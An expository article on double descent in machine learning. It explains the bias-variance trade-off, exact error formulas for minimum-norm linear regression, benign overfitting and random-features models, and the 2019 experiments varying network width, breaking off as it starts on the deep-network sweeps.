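# Deep double descent: how model capacity affects test error and robustness

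## Capacity, test error and the bias-variance trade-off

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak occurs near the size at which the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. Statisticians knew about the first fall and the rise long before the whole pattern had a name. They drew a U-shaped curve and advised choosing the model size at the bottom. The second fall matters because engineers now routinely build working neural networks far larger than that advice would allow.

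### Models, data and error

Almost all of this work concerns supervised learning, in which a training algorithm receives labelled examples and adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until the model's outputs match the labels. Training error is the error on those examples, and test error is the error on new examples from the same source. In classification, the error is normally the share of wrong answers. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the empirical error of a model $h$ as the fraction of training examples that $h$ labels wrongly. It defines the true risk as the probability that $h$ gives the wrong answer for a new input $X$ with label $Y$, drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. Researchers cannot compute the true risk because that distribution is unknown, so they estimate it by the error on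 labelled examples held back from training.

Much of the evidence comes from a few small image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in a hundred classes.

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function. The weights are the network's parameters. Width is the number of units per layer, or of channels in an image network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes a sequence of words or word fragments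 and mixes in information from the other positions at each position.

Researchers usually change a network's size by varying its width. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) gave the successive stages of their ResNets $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ channels and varied $k$, which is 64 in the standard ResNet18. Doubling $k$ roughly quadruples the parameter count because it doubles both the input and output channels of most layers. Their five-layer convolutional network has 1,558,026 parameters at $k=64$. For Transformers, they varied the length of the vector that represents each word fragment.

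Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss on that batch, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

Capacity is how rich a set of functions a model and its training procedure can fit. The best-known formal measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of points to which a class of models can give every possible combination of labels. For linear classifiers on $d$ features, it is at most $d+1$ (Lafon and Thomas, 2021, *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*). Experimenters mostly count parameters instead, which is easy but a debatable measure of capacity.

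Regularisation is anything that steers training towards simpler solutions. Weight decay (called ridge in linear regression) penalises the sum of the squared weights. Early stopping ends training once the error on a held-out set stops improving. Data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped or flipped copies of the training images, often has a similar effect. Many experiments also add label noise on purpose. In Nakkiran and colleagues' version, each training example keeps its correct label with probability $1-p$ and otherwise gets a random wrong one. They draw the wrong labels once, before training, so the labels stay the same in every epoch.

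### The decomposition and the U-shaped curve

Suppose the quantity to predict is $Y=f(x)+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true relationship and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A training procedure sees a random training set $S$ and produces a predictor $h_S$. A different training set would have produced a different predictor, so write $\bar h(x)$ for the average prediction at $x$ over all the training sets of that size. The expected squared error at $x$ is then

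$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-h_S(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{(f(x)-\bar h(x))^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S\big[(h_S(x)-\bar h(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The bias-variance decomposition follows from writing the error $Y-h_S$ as the sum of $\varepsilon$, $f-\bar h$ and $\bar h-h_S$, then squaring and averaging. The cross terms vanish because the noise in a new example has mean zero and does not depend on the training set, and because $\bar h-h_S$ averages to zero by the definition of $\bar h$.

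Bias is the error of the average prediction, and variance is the scatter of predictions around that average. No predictor can remove the noise term. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, illustrate bias and variance with two extreme cases. A predictor that ignores the data has no variance and probably a large bias. A curve through every data point has no bias at those points, but it copies the noise in each label, so its variance there equals the variance of the noise.

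A model that is too small cannot represent $f$ and underfits, so its bias is high. A larger model has less bias but also fits the chance features of its particular training set, so its variance is high and it overfits. Because bias falls and variance rises as the model grows, their combined error follows a U-shaped curve with a minimum at an intermediate size. Geman and colleagues stated the trade-off as a rule: "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance".

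The bias-variance decomposition is a theorem, but it does not imply the trade-off, which is the expectation that variance rises as bias falls. Lower bias would force higher variance if the total error were fixed, but the total changes with the model, so the decomposition allows both terms to fall together. The theorem also applies to squared error, and the share of wrong answers, which most image experiments report, does not split as cleanly.

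*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) reviews the evidence for the expected trade-off. The evidence is good for some methods: experiments with nearest-neighbour averaging, splines and decision trees show the trade-off, and in linear regression the variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as long as there are enough data to determine them all. The evidence for neural networks was much weaker. It consisted largely of upper bounds on error that grow with network size, which don't show that the error itself grows.

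In Geman and colleagues' own experiment on handwritten digits, variance dropped for the largest networks. They attributed the drop to convergence problems and early stopping. Neal takes the same plots as a sign that there was never strong evidence for the trade-off in network size. Neal seems right about the evidence, but the 1992 explanation was reasonable, because early stopping does reduce variance and the experiment could not separate its effect from that of width.

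### Networks that can fit anything

Large networks used in practice did not fit the U-shaped curve. Lafon and Thomas give the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training examples; its successors VGG-16 and VGG-19 each had more than 100 million parameters. According to the U-shaped curve, networks this large should have overfit badly. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) ran a controlled test that varied the number of units in two-layer networks trained without explicit regularisation. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, yet test error kept falling as the networks grew past that size.

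In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether such networks have less capacity than their parameter counts suggest, perhaps because gradient descent only reaches simple functions. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings as before. The pictures now carried no information about the labels, so the networks could only reduce training error by memorising. They memorised the labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The table gives results without weight decay or data augmentation.

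| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet type (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. All three networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, yet their accuracy on new images differs by more than thirty points. Neither parameter count nor the ability to fit random labels can account for this difference, since the networks are similar in size and each can memorise the whole training set. Explicit regularisation does not explain good test accuracy either. It gave the Inception network useful gains, with weight decay raising test accuracy from 85.75%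 to 86.03% and random cropping raising it to 89.31%, but the network already predicted well without it.

As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, none of this refutes the classical theory, which guarantees a small gap between training and test error when capacity is small relative to the amount of data. When capacity is large, the theory no longer guarantees a small gap, but it does not predict a large one either. The random-label results do show that small capacity cannot explain why a network that can memorise noise generalises.

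When data are noisy, even the best possible classifier errs on some share $q$ of new examples. A model with zero training error then has a gap of at least $q$ between its training and test error, however much data it is trained on. No valid bound on this gap can be smaller than $q$, so a bound of this kind cannot show that such a model is close to the best possible.

### Interpolation and double descent

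A model interpolates its training data when it fits them with zero, or nearly zero, training error. The interpolation threshold is the capacity at which a model can only just do this. A linear model with one output normally reaches the threshold when it has as many parameters as training examples. In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) expected the threshold for $K$ classes to be near $K$ parameters per training example, and found it there in a small network on MNIST. A model with more capacity than it needs to interpolate is over-parameterised.

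Belkin and colleagues proposed a single curve, which they called double descent, to describe both the textbook U and the good performance of large networks. As capacity grows with the training set fixed, training error falls steadily to zero at the threshold and stays there. Test error falls to the bottom of the U and then rises, steeply near the threshold, where it peaks. Beyond the threshold it falls again, typically to below the bottom of the U. All the models past the threshold fit the training data equally well, so their test errors must differ because of which of the many fitting functions the training procedure picks. The procedure's preference for some of these functions over others is called inductive bias, and Belkin and colleagues suggest that larger models allow smoother choices.

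Test error can be plotted against quantities other than model size. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with about zero error, and longer training raises that number even when the network stays the same. They therefore distinguish model-wise, epoch-wise and sample-wise effects, which come from varying the size of the model, the length of training and the amount of data, respectively.

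Belkin and colleagues offered several reasons why the pattern had escaped notice. Classical statisticians mostly used a small, fixed set of features, and when they used richer models they regularised them, which flattens the peak. In neural networks, the peak occupies a narrow range of model sizes that a coarse sweep can miss, and early stopping hides it.

In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a letter to the journal that had published Belkin's paper, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) traced the peak in test error back to 1989. That year Vallet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial data and took the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters among those that fit the data exactly. They varied the number of examples $n$ instead of the number of parameters $N$, and the error still peaked. In 1990 Opper and colleagues published the first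 theoretical result, for $N$ going to infinity: in certain settings the error falls as soon as $n/N$ moves away from 1, in either direction. In 2000 Duin published curves of error against the number of features, on real data, that look much like Belkin's.

Some of the same early papers found methods with no peak. The linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, improved steadily. So the peak depends on the fitting rule as well as size. Loog and colleagues grant that the 2019 work went significantly further, to two-layer neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). That work also introduced the claim that the phenomenon is general.

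### Clean, robust and worst-group error

The definition of test error above assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples and that nobody has tampered with them. "Robustness" refers to how well a model performs when either assumption fails, or on particular people or cases for which its error is higher than the average.

Clean error is the ordinary test error, on unaltered inputs. Robust error is the error when an adversary may alter each input within a fixed limit, for instance by changing every pixel by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$:

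$$\mathbb P\big[\text{there is a }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\text{ and }h(X+\delta)\neq Y\big].$$

The adversary can leave an input unchanged, so robust error is never lower than clean error. Researchers estimate robust error by running an attack algorithm against the model, and a weak attack gives an estimate that is too low. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to make it fail.

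Shifted data come from a different source than the training set, such as another camera or hospital, and involve no attacker.

Worst-group error is the error on the subgroup of the data that a model handles worst. It can be high even when the test data come from the same source as the training data, and average error can hide it almost completely. For example, if a model errs on 60% of cases in a group that makes up 5% of the data and on 2% of the rest, its test error is 4.9% and its worst-group error is 60%.

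## Exact calculations on linear models

In least-squares regression the test error has an exact formula, and the formula shows what goes wrong at the interpolation threshold.

### The unique fit and the minimum-norm fit

Suppose each example has a vector $x$ of $p$ features and a label $y=x^\top\beta+\varepsilon$, where the true coefficients $\beta$ are unknown and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The feature vectors of the $n$ training examples form the rows of an $n\times p$ matrix $X$, their labels form a vector $\mathbf y$, and their noise forms a vector $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$. Least squares chooses the coefficients $\hat\beta$ that minimise the sum of squared differences between $X\hat\beta$ and $\mathbf y$.

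With fewer features than examples, there are more equations than unknowns. An exact fit is normally impossible and exactly one set of coefficients comes closest:

$$\hat\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\mathbf y=\beta+(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\boldsymbol\varepsilon.$$

The right-hand side comes from substituting $\mathbf y=X\beta+\boldsymbol\varepsilon$. The estimate is correct on average, and all of its error comes from noise.

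With more features than examples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. If $\hat\beta$ fits, so does $\hat\beta+v$ for any $v$ with $Xv=0$. The minimum-norm solution is

$$\hat\beta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\mathbf y.$$

Multiplying $\hat\beta$ by $X$ gives $\mathbf y$, so $\hat\beta$ fits the data exactly. Any other exact fit is $\hat\beta+v$ for some nonzero $v$ with $Xv=0$. Such a $v$ is perpendicular to every row of $X$, and therefore to $\hat\beta$, which is a weighted sum of those rows. By Pythagoras, $\|\hat\beta+v\|^2=\|\hat\beta\|^2+\|v\|^2$, so every other exact fit has a larger norm.

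Lafon and Thomas prove that plain gradient descent converges to this minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps. Each step adds a combination of the rows of $X$ to the coefficients, so the coefficients stay in the span of the rows, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit in that span. If training starts elsewhere, any part of the starting point perpendicular to the rows remains in the final coefficients, because no step changes it.

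### Why the error explodes near p = n

Linear algebra allows us to break $X$ into a set of perpendicular directions. Each has a unit vector $u_i$ in the space of examples, a unit vector $v_i$ in the space of features, and a strength $s_i$, called a singular value. On both sides of the threshold, the noise enters the fitted coefficients as

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i^\top\boldsymbol\varepsilon}{s_i}\,v_i,\qquad\text{with average squared length}\qquad \sigma^2\sum_i\frac{1}{s_i^2}.$$

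The fit divides by the singular values, so one singular value of 0.1 adds $100\sigma^2$ to the error by itself.

$X$ has tiny singular values when $p$ is close to $n$ because each row then lies almost entirely in the span of the others. Take $p\ge n$ and let every feature be an independent standard normal number, so that each row of $X$ has squared length near $p$. To fit one example's label without changing the fit to the others, least squares can use only the component of its row perpendicular to the span of the other $n-1$ rows. That component lies in a space of $p-n+1$ dimensions, so its squared length is a sum of $p-n+1$ squared standard normals. The sum is large at $p=2n$, but at $p=n$ it is a single squared normal, so the row has length about $\sqrt p$ while its perpendicular component has length only about 1. The coefficients must then be very large to reproduce the noise in that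 label. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes the same effect by adding one example to a data set with $n=p-1$. The new example supplies the last missing direction, but its component in that direction is small compared with its length.

The same picture gives the exact formula. The reciprocal of a sum of $k$ squared standard normals has mean $1/(k-2)$, or infinite mean if $k\le 2$. Here $k=p-n+1$, so summing over the $n$ examples gives $n/(p-n-1)$. Below the threshold, applying the same argument to the columns of $X$ instead of the rows gives $p/(n-p-1)$.

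Above the threshold there is another source of error. Even without noise, the minimum-norm fit recovers only the part of $\beta$ that lies in the span of the rows. This span has $n$ random dimensions out of $p$, so on average the fit captures a share $n/p$ of the signal $\|\beta\|^2$ and misses the rest. The excess error, which is the test error minus the unavoidable $\sigma^2$, is therefore

$$\text{excess error}=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & p\le n-2,\\[2ex] \|\beta\|^2\Big(1-\dfrac np\Big)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & p\ge n+2.\end{cases}$$

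For the three sizes in between, the average error is infinite, although any particular fit has a finite error. The upper line comes from Breiman and Freedman (1983). *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proved the lower line without requiring $n$ or $p$ to be large. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) obtained the same curve in the limit of large $n$ and $p$ for independent features that need not be normal.

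Take 100 examples, noise variance 1 and signal 5.

| Features $p$ | Missed signal | Amplified noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 0.45 | 11.11 | 11.57 |
| 200 | 2.50 | 1.01 | 3.51 |
| 1000 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 5. The fitted model does worse than that at every size from 83 to 126 features. Past the peak, the error falls a second time, to about 3.49 near 180 features. It then climbs back towards 5, because the amplified noise has almost vanished and the fit is missing nearly all the signal. The largest model is therefore a bad choice. The best entry in the table has 50 features, and fewer would be better still.

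At $p=200$, the error from the missed signal is half squared bias and half variance in the usual sense. The average fit over many training sets is $\beta/2$, so the squared bias is $5\times 0.25=1.25$. The other 1.25 is variance, because each training set covers a different half of the feature space. Nakkiran counts it this way. Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed and average only over the noise, so they call the whole 2.5 bias. The total is the same, but disagreements about whether bias or variance causes a peak often come down to this choice.

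The table is also a poor guide to choosing a model size because each row is a different problem. The signal is 5 in every row and always lies entirely within the $p$ features. A model with 50 features can therefore represent its whole signal and has no bias, so there is no first descent and no reason to add features.

### Weak features, and when the largest model wins

Belkin, Hsu and Xu kept the problem fixed, with a label that depends on $D$ features, and varied the number $p$ of those features, picked at random, that the model uses. The unused features act as noise because they affect the label but are not available to the model. The formula for excess error keeps its form, with two changes. The amplified noise now includes the unused signal as well as $\sigma^2$, and the unused signal is also added once as a separate error term.

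One of the paper's examples has $D=100$ features, $n=40$ examples, total signal 1 and noise variance $1/25$. At $p=60$, the model uses features that carry 0.6 of the signal and fails to recover a third of that, which adds 0.20 to the error. The unused features carry the other 0.40 of the signal, which adds 0.40. The unused signal plus noise is 0.44, and multiplying it by the amplification factor $40/(60-40-1)=2.11$ adds another 0.93. The three terms sum to 1.53. The same calculation applies to other values of $p$.

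| Features used | Unused signal | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 25.70 |
| 42 | 0.58 | 25.40 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 1.53 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.63 |

Here the largest model does have the lowest error. Each feature added past the threshold lets the model use signal that had acted as noise, and also gives it more freedom in fitting the data. By their theorem, the full model is best whenever the ratio of signal to noise exceeds $D/(D-n-1)$. That bound is $100/59\approx1.69$ here and the ratio is 25, which is consistent with the table. If we raise the noise variance to 1, the ratio drops below the bound. The full model then has an excess error of $0.60+40/59=1.28$, which is worse than the 1.00 from predicting zero.

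With 40 examples and 100 features that the analyst can't rank, even the full model's error is only 37% lower than that of predicting zero. The error rises from $p=0$, so there is no first descent. The result also depends on choosing features without knowing which are useful. Belkin, Hsu and Xu contrast this with a "prescient" model that adds the most useful features first, when the squared coefficients fall off as $1/j^2$. With the same signal, noise and sample size, their formula gives the best prescient model about 14 features and an excess error of 0.08, compared with 0.63 for the full model. So an analyst who knows which variables matter should still choose a small model, as textbooks advise. The case for large models applies when an analyst has many features and doesn't know how to rank them.

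*Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) extends the analysis of a second model from the same 2019 work, whose features are waves of different frequencies. The original analysis covered only noise-free data and $p>n$. It also assumed that every sub-block of the Fourier matrix has full rank, which Xu and colleagues show is false, for instance when $D=4$. With a more careful inverse, the old formula still holds, and the new one covers noisy data and both sides of the threshold. They conclude that over-parameterised models tend to do better at low noise and that small ones can do better at high noise. Comparing the minima of their two formulas gives a more precise rule. The full model is best if the total noise is smaller than the total signal, and otherwise the best model uses no features.

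Hastie and colleagues found a setting in which the error keeps falling past the threshold, however large the model gets. A few hidden variables determine the label, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them, so adding features averages out the noise. In simulations with 20 hidden variables, the error fell steadily past the threshold, as their formula predicted. Once the model was large enough, the best ridge penalty in this setting was zero. They also found that when the features are independent and the model uses only some of them, the lowest error can lie past the threshold, but the error eventually rises again.

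*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) plots double descent in a ResNet-18 beside double descent in a linear model. Each feature of the linear model is the label itself plus a standard normal error. This is the purest hidden-variable case, because averaging $p$ such features leaves an error of variance $1/p$. The similarity of the two curves is weak evidence that they share a cause, since the linear model is constructed so that extra features help.

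### When fitting the noise does no harm

A model can reproduce every noisy label and still predict almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm fit. The answer depends on how the variance of the data spreads over directions in feature space. Call the variances along the principal directions $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ and define two effective ranks of what remains after the top $k$:

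$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both count the remaining directions if all have equal variance, and both are smaller if a few dominate. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant $b$ times $n$. Then, up to constant factors, noise contributes

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

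to the excess error. The top $k^*$ directions behave like an ordinary regression with $k^*$ features, which costs $k^*/n$. The remaining directions absorb the noise, and the more of them there are, the less it matters. A separate condition protects the signal: the total variance relative to the largest, $r_0$, must be small compared with $n$. Overfitting is benign when $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ all go to zero.

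Consider 1,000 examples with ten strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones of variance 0.0001. The strong and weak directions each have a total variance of 10, so $r_0=20$ and $r_0/n=0.02$. After removing the top ten, both effective ranks equal 100,000. If $b$ is below 100, then $k^*=10$ and the noise term is $\sigma^2(0.01+0.01)$. The model fits every label exactly, and the noise adds about 2% of its variance to the test error, up to those constants.

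The weak directions do this by acting as a ridge penalty of about 10, because they add about 10 to every diagonal entry of $XX^\top$ and little elsewhere. The noise ends up in the coefficients on the weak directions, and these coefficients hardly affect predictions because new examples vary so little along those directions.

The isotropic model in the first table fails the other condition, that $r_0/n$ be small. With 1,000 equal directions and 100 examples, $r_0/n=10$, and the model loses 90% of its signal. The noise adds little error, since $n/R_0=0.1$, close to the exact noise term of 0.11.

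Bartlett and colleagues give two families of examples of benign overfitting. In infinitely many dimensions with a fixed pattern of variances, $\lambda_k=k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$ is benign only if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$. In finitely many dimensions, benign overfitting occurs much more widely. Variances that decay very quickly become benign once a small equal amount is added in every direction, provided that the dimension far exceeds $n$ and the total addition is small relative to $n$ but not exponentially small. If $k^*$ is comparable with $n$, the excess error stays above a constant multiple of the noise, so the overfitting is not benign.

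### Random features and a second peak

In plain linear regression the number of parameters equals the number of inputs, so changing the model size also changes the input dimension. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) varied them separately by using a two-layer network with $d$ inputs and $p$ hidden units. The network has random, fixed first-layer weights, and ridge regression sets only the output weights. They calculated the exact test error as $p$, $d$ and the number of training examples $n$ go to infinity in fixed proportions.

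The peak is at $p=n$, regardless of $d$. One of Mei and Montanari's plots uses a linear true function, noiseless labels, $n=3d$, and a negligible ridge penalty of $10^{-8}$, and the test error still rises sharply at $p=3d$. The non-linearity of the hidden units acts like label noise here, because in this limit each unit behaves like a linear function of the inputs plus independent random noise. Mei and Montanari point out that this matters in practice because many machine learning tasks have nearly clean labels.

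For any fixed penalty they examined, the error was lowest when the network was extremely wide. Above a critical signal-to-noise ratio, the best penalty also shrinks to zero, so the best model is a huge one that interpolates its data. Isotropic regression could not reproduce this behaviour. With an optimal penalty, however, the double descent disappears. In the proof, they let the network grow first and shrink the penalty afterwards, and they only conjecture that the true minimum-norm fit gives the same curve.

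d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, used the same model to ask what happens as the number of examples varies. They found two places where the error can peak:

- At $n=d$, as many examples as inputs. Only label noise causes this "linear" peak.
- At $n=p$, as many examples as parameters. This "non-linear" peak comes from label noise and also from the random draw of the first-layer weights, so it survives when the labels are clean.

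D'Ascoli and colleagues reached this result by splitting the variance according to its source. This also explains an apparent conflict with Mei and Montanari, who report that the bias peaks at the threshold. Mei and Montanari average only over label noise, so when the labels are clean they count every error as bias. D'Ascoli and colleagues treat the random weights as a source of variance, so averaging several networks with different first layers should shrink the non-linear peak, and it does.

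The linear peak, at $n=d$, is usually faint because the non-linear part of the features keeps the smallest eigenvalues of the feature covariance above zero there, much as a ridge penalty would. At $n=p$ these eigenvalues reach zero. The linear peak shows clearly only when the noise is strong. With tanh units, both peaks appeared at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, but only the one at $n=p$ appeared at a ratio of 2. Fully trained three-layer networks, learning to imitate another random network on 196 inputs, showed a similar pair of peaks. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels are correlated, several small linear peaks appeared at $n<d$.

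"Triple descent" refers to a curve with two peaks, and in most cases the error does not fall before the first peak. The extra peak appears in the sample-wise curve. When d'Ascoli and colleagues held the data fixed and varied the number of parameters, they found only the familiar peak at $p=n$.

### Recent work on where the peak comes from

The formulas so far depend on random matrices, but real features are neither normal nor independent. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026) tests the explanation on measured data. It reconstructs sea surface temperatures at 44,219 grid points from a few sensors, using 1,727 weekly maps. The model describes each map as a mixture of 100 standard patterns, so the patterns correspond to parameters and the sensors to training examples.

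They tested all 16 combinations of four choices: careful or random sensor placement, measurement noise or none, maps with or without the detail that the 100 patterns cannot express, and least squares with or without regularisation. The error spiked only when the measurements included some signal outside the model, from noise or the omitted detail, and the sensors made the inversion unstable. This instability usually occurred when the number of sensors was close to 100, but sometimes with fewer. With neither noise nor omitted detail, 100 or more sensors reconstructed the maps perfectly. Regularisation removed the spike in every combination.

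This matches the algebra. Let $\eta$ be everything in the training labels that the chosen features cannot express. The error it causes on a new example $x$ is

$$\sum_i\frac{(u_i^\top\eta)(v_i^\top x)}{s_i}.$$

A term becomes very large only if the singular value $s_i$ is small, the unexplained part $\eta$ of the labels has a component along $u_i$, and the new example has a component along $v_i$. Setting the singular value or either component to zero removes the term. Both label noise and unused weak features, such as the non-linear part of a random feature, can contribute to $\eta$.

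Klishin and colleagues built their theory for particular sensor positions instead of averaging over random ones, so it predicts the whole error curve from the data themselves, in about 3 seconds compared with 50 minutes for direct simulation. They credit an earlier theory, the Generalized Aliasing Decomposition, with predicting the locations of the peaks from the structure of the selected features. "Aliasing" is an engineering term for omitted signal that is mistaken for signal the model includes. The new theory also predicts the height and shape of the peak. It implies that using exactly as many sensors as patterns, a common practice in that field, is the worst possible choice.

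Their setting is still linear, and the sensors were chosen by an algorithm or at random, not by training. But the study shows that the peak does not depend on idealised features. That was a reasonable concern, because normal, independent features "often lack practical utility", as *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) notes before relaxing the assumption.

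### From linear models to deep networks

If a deep network is wide enough and starts from suitable random weights, training barely moves each weight, so the output is nearly linear in the weight changes. The features of this linear model are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. Gradient descent on squared error finds the smallest weight change that fits the data, which is again the minimum-norm solution. Theorists call this regime lazy training.

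Even in that regime, the theorems above need extra assumptions. Hastie and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that replacing the real features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance should leave the test error unchanged. They prove this for one non-linear model and regard it as plausible more widely. Bartlett and colleagues note that lazy networks have a large but finite dimension and the slowly decaying variances that benign overfitting requires. But their proof needs features built from independent components, which these networks lack, so they say their results do not apply directly.

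The larger difficulty is that useful networks learn their features during training, and a wider network may learn different ones. In the weak-feature model, a larger $p$ only adds columns from a table fixed in advance. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge that learning the features could change how an interpolating model behaves. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that theorems about lazy training, in which features stay nearly fixed, may explain why a wide network's training converges without explaining feature learning. These formulas therefore cannot predict the best width for a ResNet or whether its second descent will end below the first minimum. The weak-feature example does show how much both depend on the order in which useful features are added.

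The squared-error formulas do not cover classification. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019) did the corresponding analysis for two classes in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*. They also found double descent, but the positions of the peak and of the lowest error depended on how the data were generated. Together with a companion analysis, their results show that the choice of loss function matters as well. Even among linear models, then, the rule that the peak sits at $p=n$ is specific to regression with one output.

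The calculations justify three expectations about networks. The peak in test error should grow with label noise, because the fit amplifies noise, and shrink with regularisation. If a network's features already capture nearly everything in the labels, there may be no visible peak. Experimenters can check all three by training networks of many widths on the same data.

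## Experiments that vary network size

Belkin and colleagues drew attention to double descent in 2019 with fairly small experiments. Most of these experiments used models intermediate between linear regression and a trained neural network.

### Random features and a small network (2019)

For their main experiment, Belkin and colleagues turned each of 10,000 MNIST images into $N$ random Fourier features. Each feature is a wave whose phase is a random weighted sum of the pixels. Each label is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the correct digit and 0s elsewhere. The random weights stay fixed, and least squares sets only the coefficients on the features. Past the threshold, where many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, they used the set with the smallest norm.

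With few features, the test error followed the usual U-shaped curve. It then peaked at $N=10{,}000$, where the number of features equals the number of images, and the classifier there had no predictive ability. Past the peak, the error fell below the bottom of the U. The best model was the limit of infinitely many features, which can be fitted directly as a kernel machine. The coefficient norm also peaked at $N=10{,}000$ and shrank afterwards. In a toy example with ten points on a line, the fit with 40 random features had a coefficient norm of about 695, while the fit with 4,000 features had a norm of about 159 and looked smoother.

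The same peak appeared at $N=n$ for CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, recorded speech and newsgroup posts, each with 10,000 training examples. The number of classes did not affect the peak's position, even for the speech data, which have 48. Each class has its own coefficients on the shared features, so fitting $K$ classes consists of $K$ separate regressions, each with $N$ unknowns and $n$ equations.

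A network with one hidden layer also trains its first-layer weights, and those serve all the classes at once. For this network Belkin and colleagues compared the total number of parameters with $nK$, the total number of values the network has to match. They used 4,000 MNIST images, each with 784 pixels. With $H$ hidden units and 10 classes, the threshold should be where

$$(784+1)H+(H+1)\times 10 \;=\; 795H+10 \;=\; 4{,}000\times 10,$$

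which gives $H\approx 50.3$. The test error did peak at about 50 hidden units. The rule is a heuristic, because the network is not linear in its parameters and counting equations against unknowns guarantees nothing.

The longer preprint, *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018), describes a training procedure that changed at the interpolation threshold, where test error peaks, so the change might have contributed to the peak. Below the threshold, each network started from the trained weights of the next smaller one. The step size shrank by 10% every 500 epochs, and training stopped at zero classification error or after 6,000 epochs. Above the threshold, each network started from random weights and trained for 6,000 epochs with a fixed step size. Belkin and colleagues reused weights because small networks often get stuck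 in poor solutions, which makes the curve erratic. They also repeated the MNIST experiment with random starting weights at every size. The results were much noisier, but the peak was still there, so weight reuse does not explain it.

They applied the same rule to ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, and got a threshold near a billion parameters. Most image networks of the time were smaller, so they concluded that the classical U-shaped curve described them better.

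### The 2019 sweeps of deep networks

Later the same year, Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the peak in the kinds of network that engineers used in practice. They varied the width, but not the depth, of a ResNet18, a five-layer convolutional network, and a six-layer Transformer. They trained the image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained the Transformers to translate from German to English, using about 160,000 sentences from TED talks, and from English to French, using 200,000 sentences.

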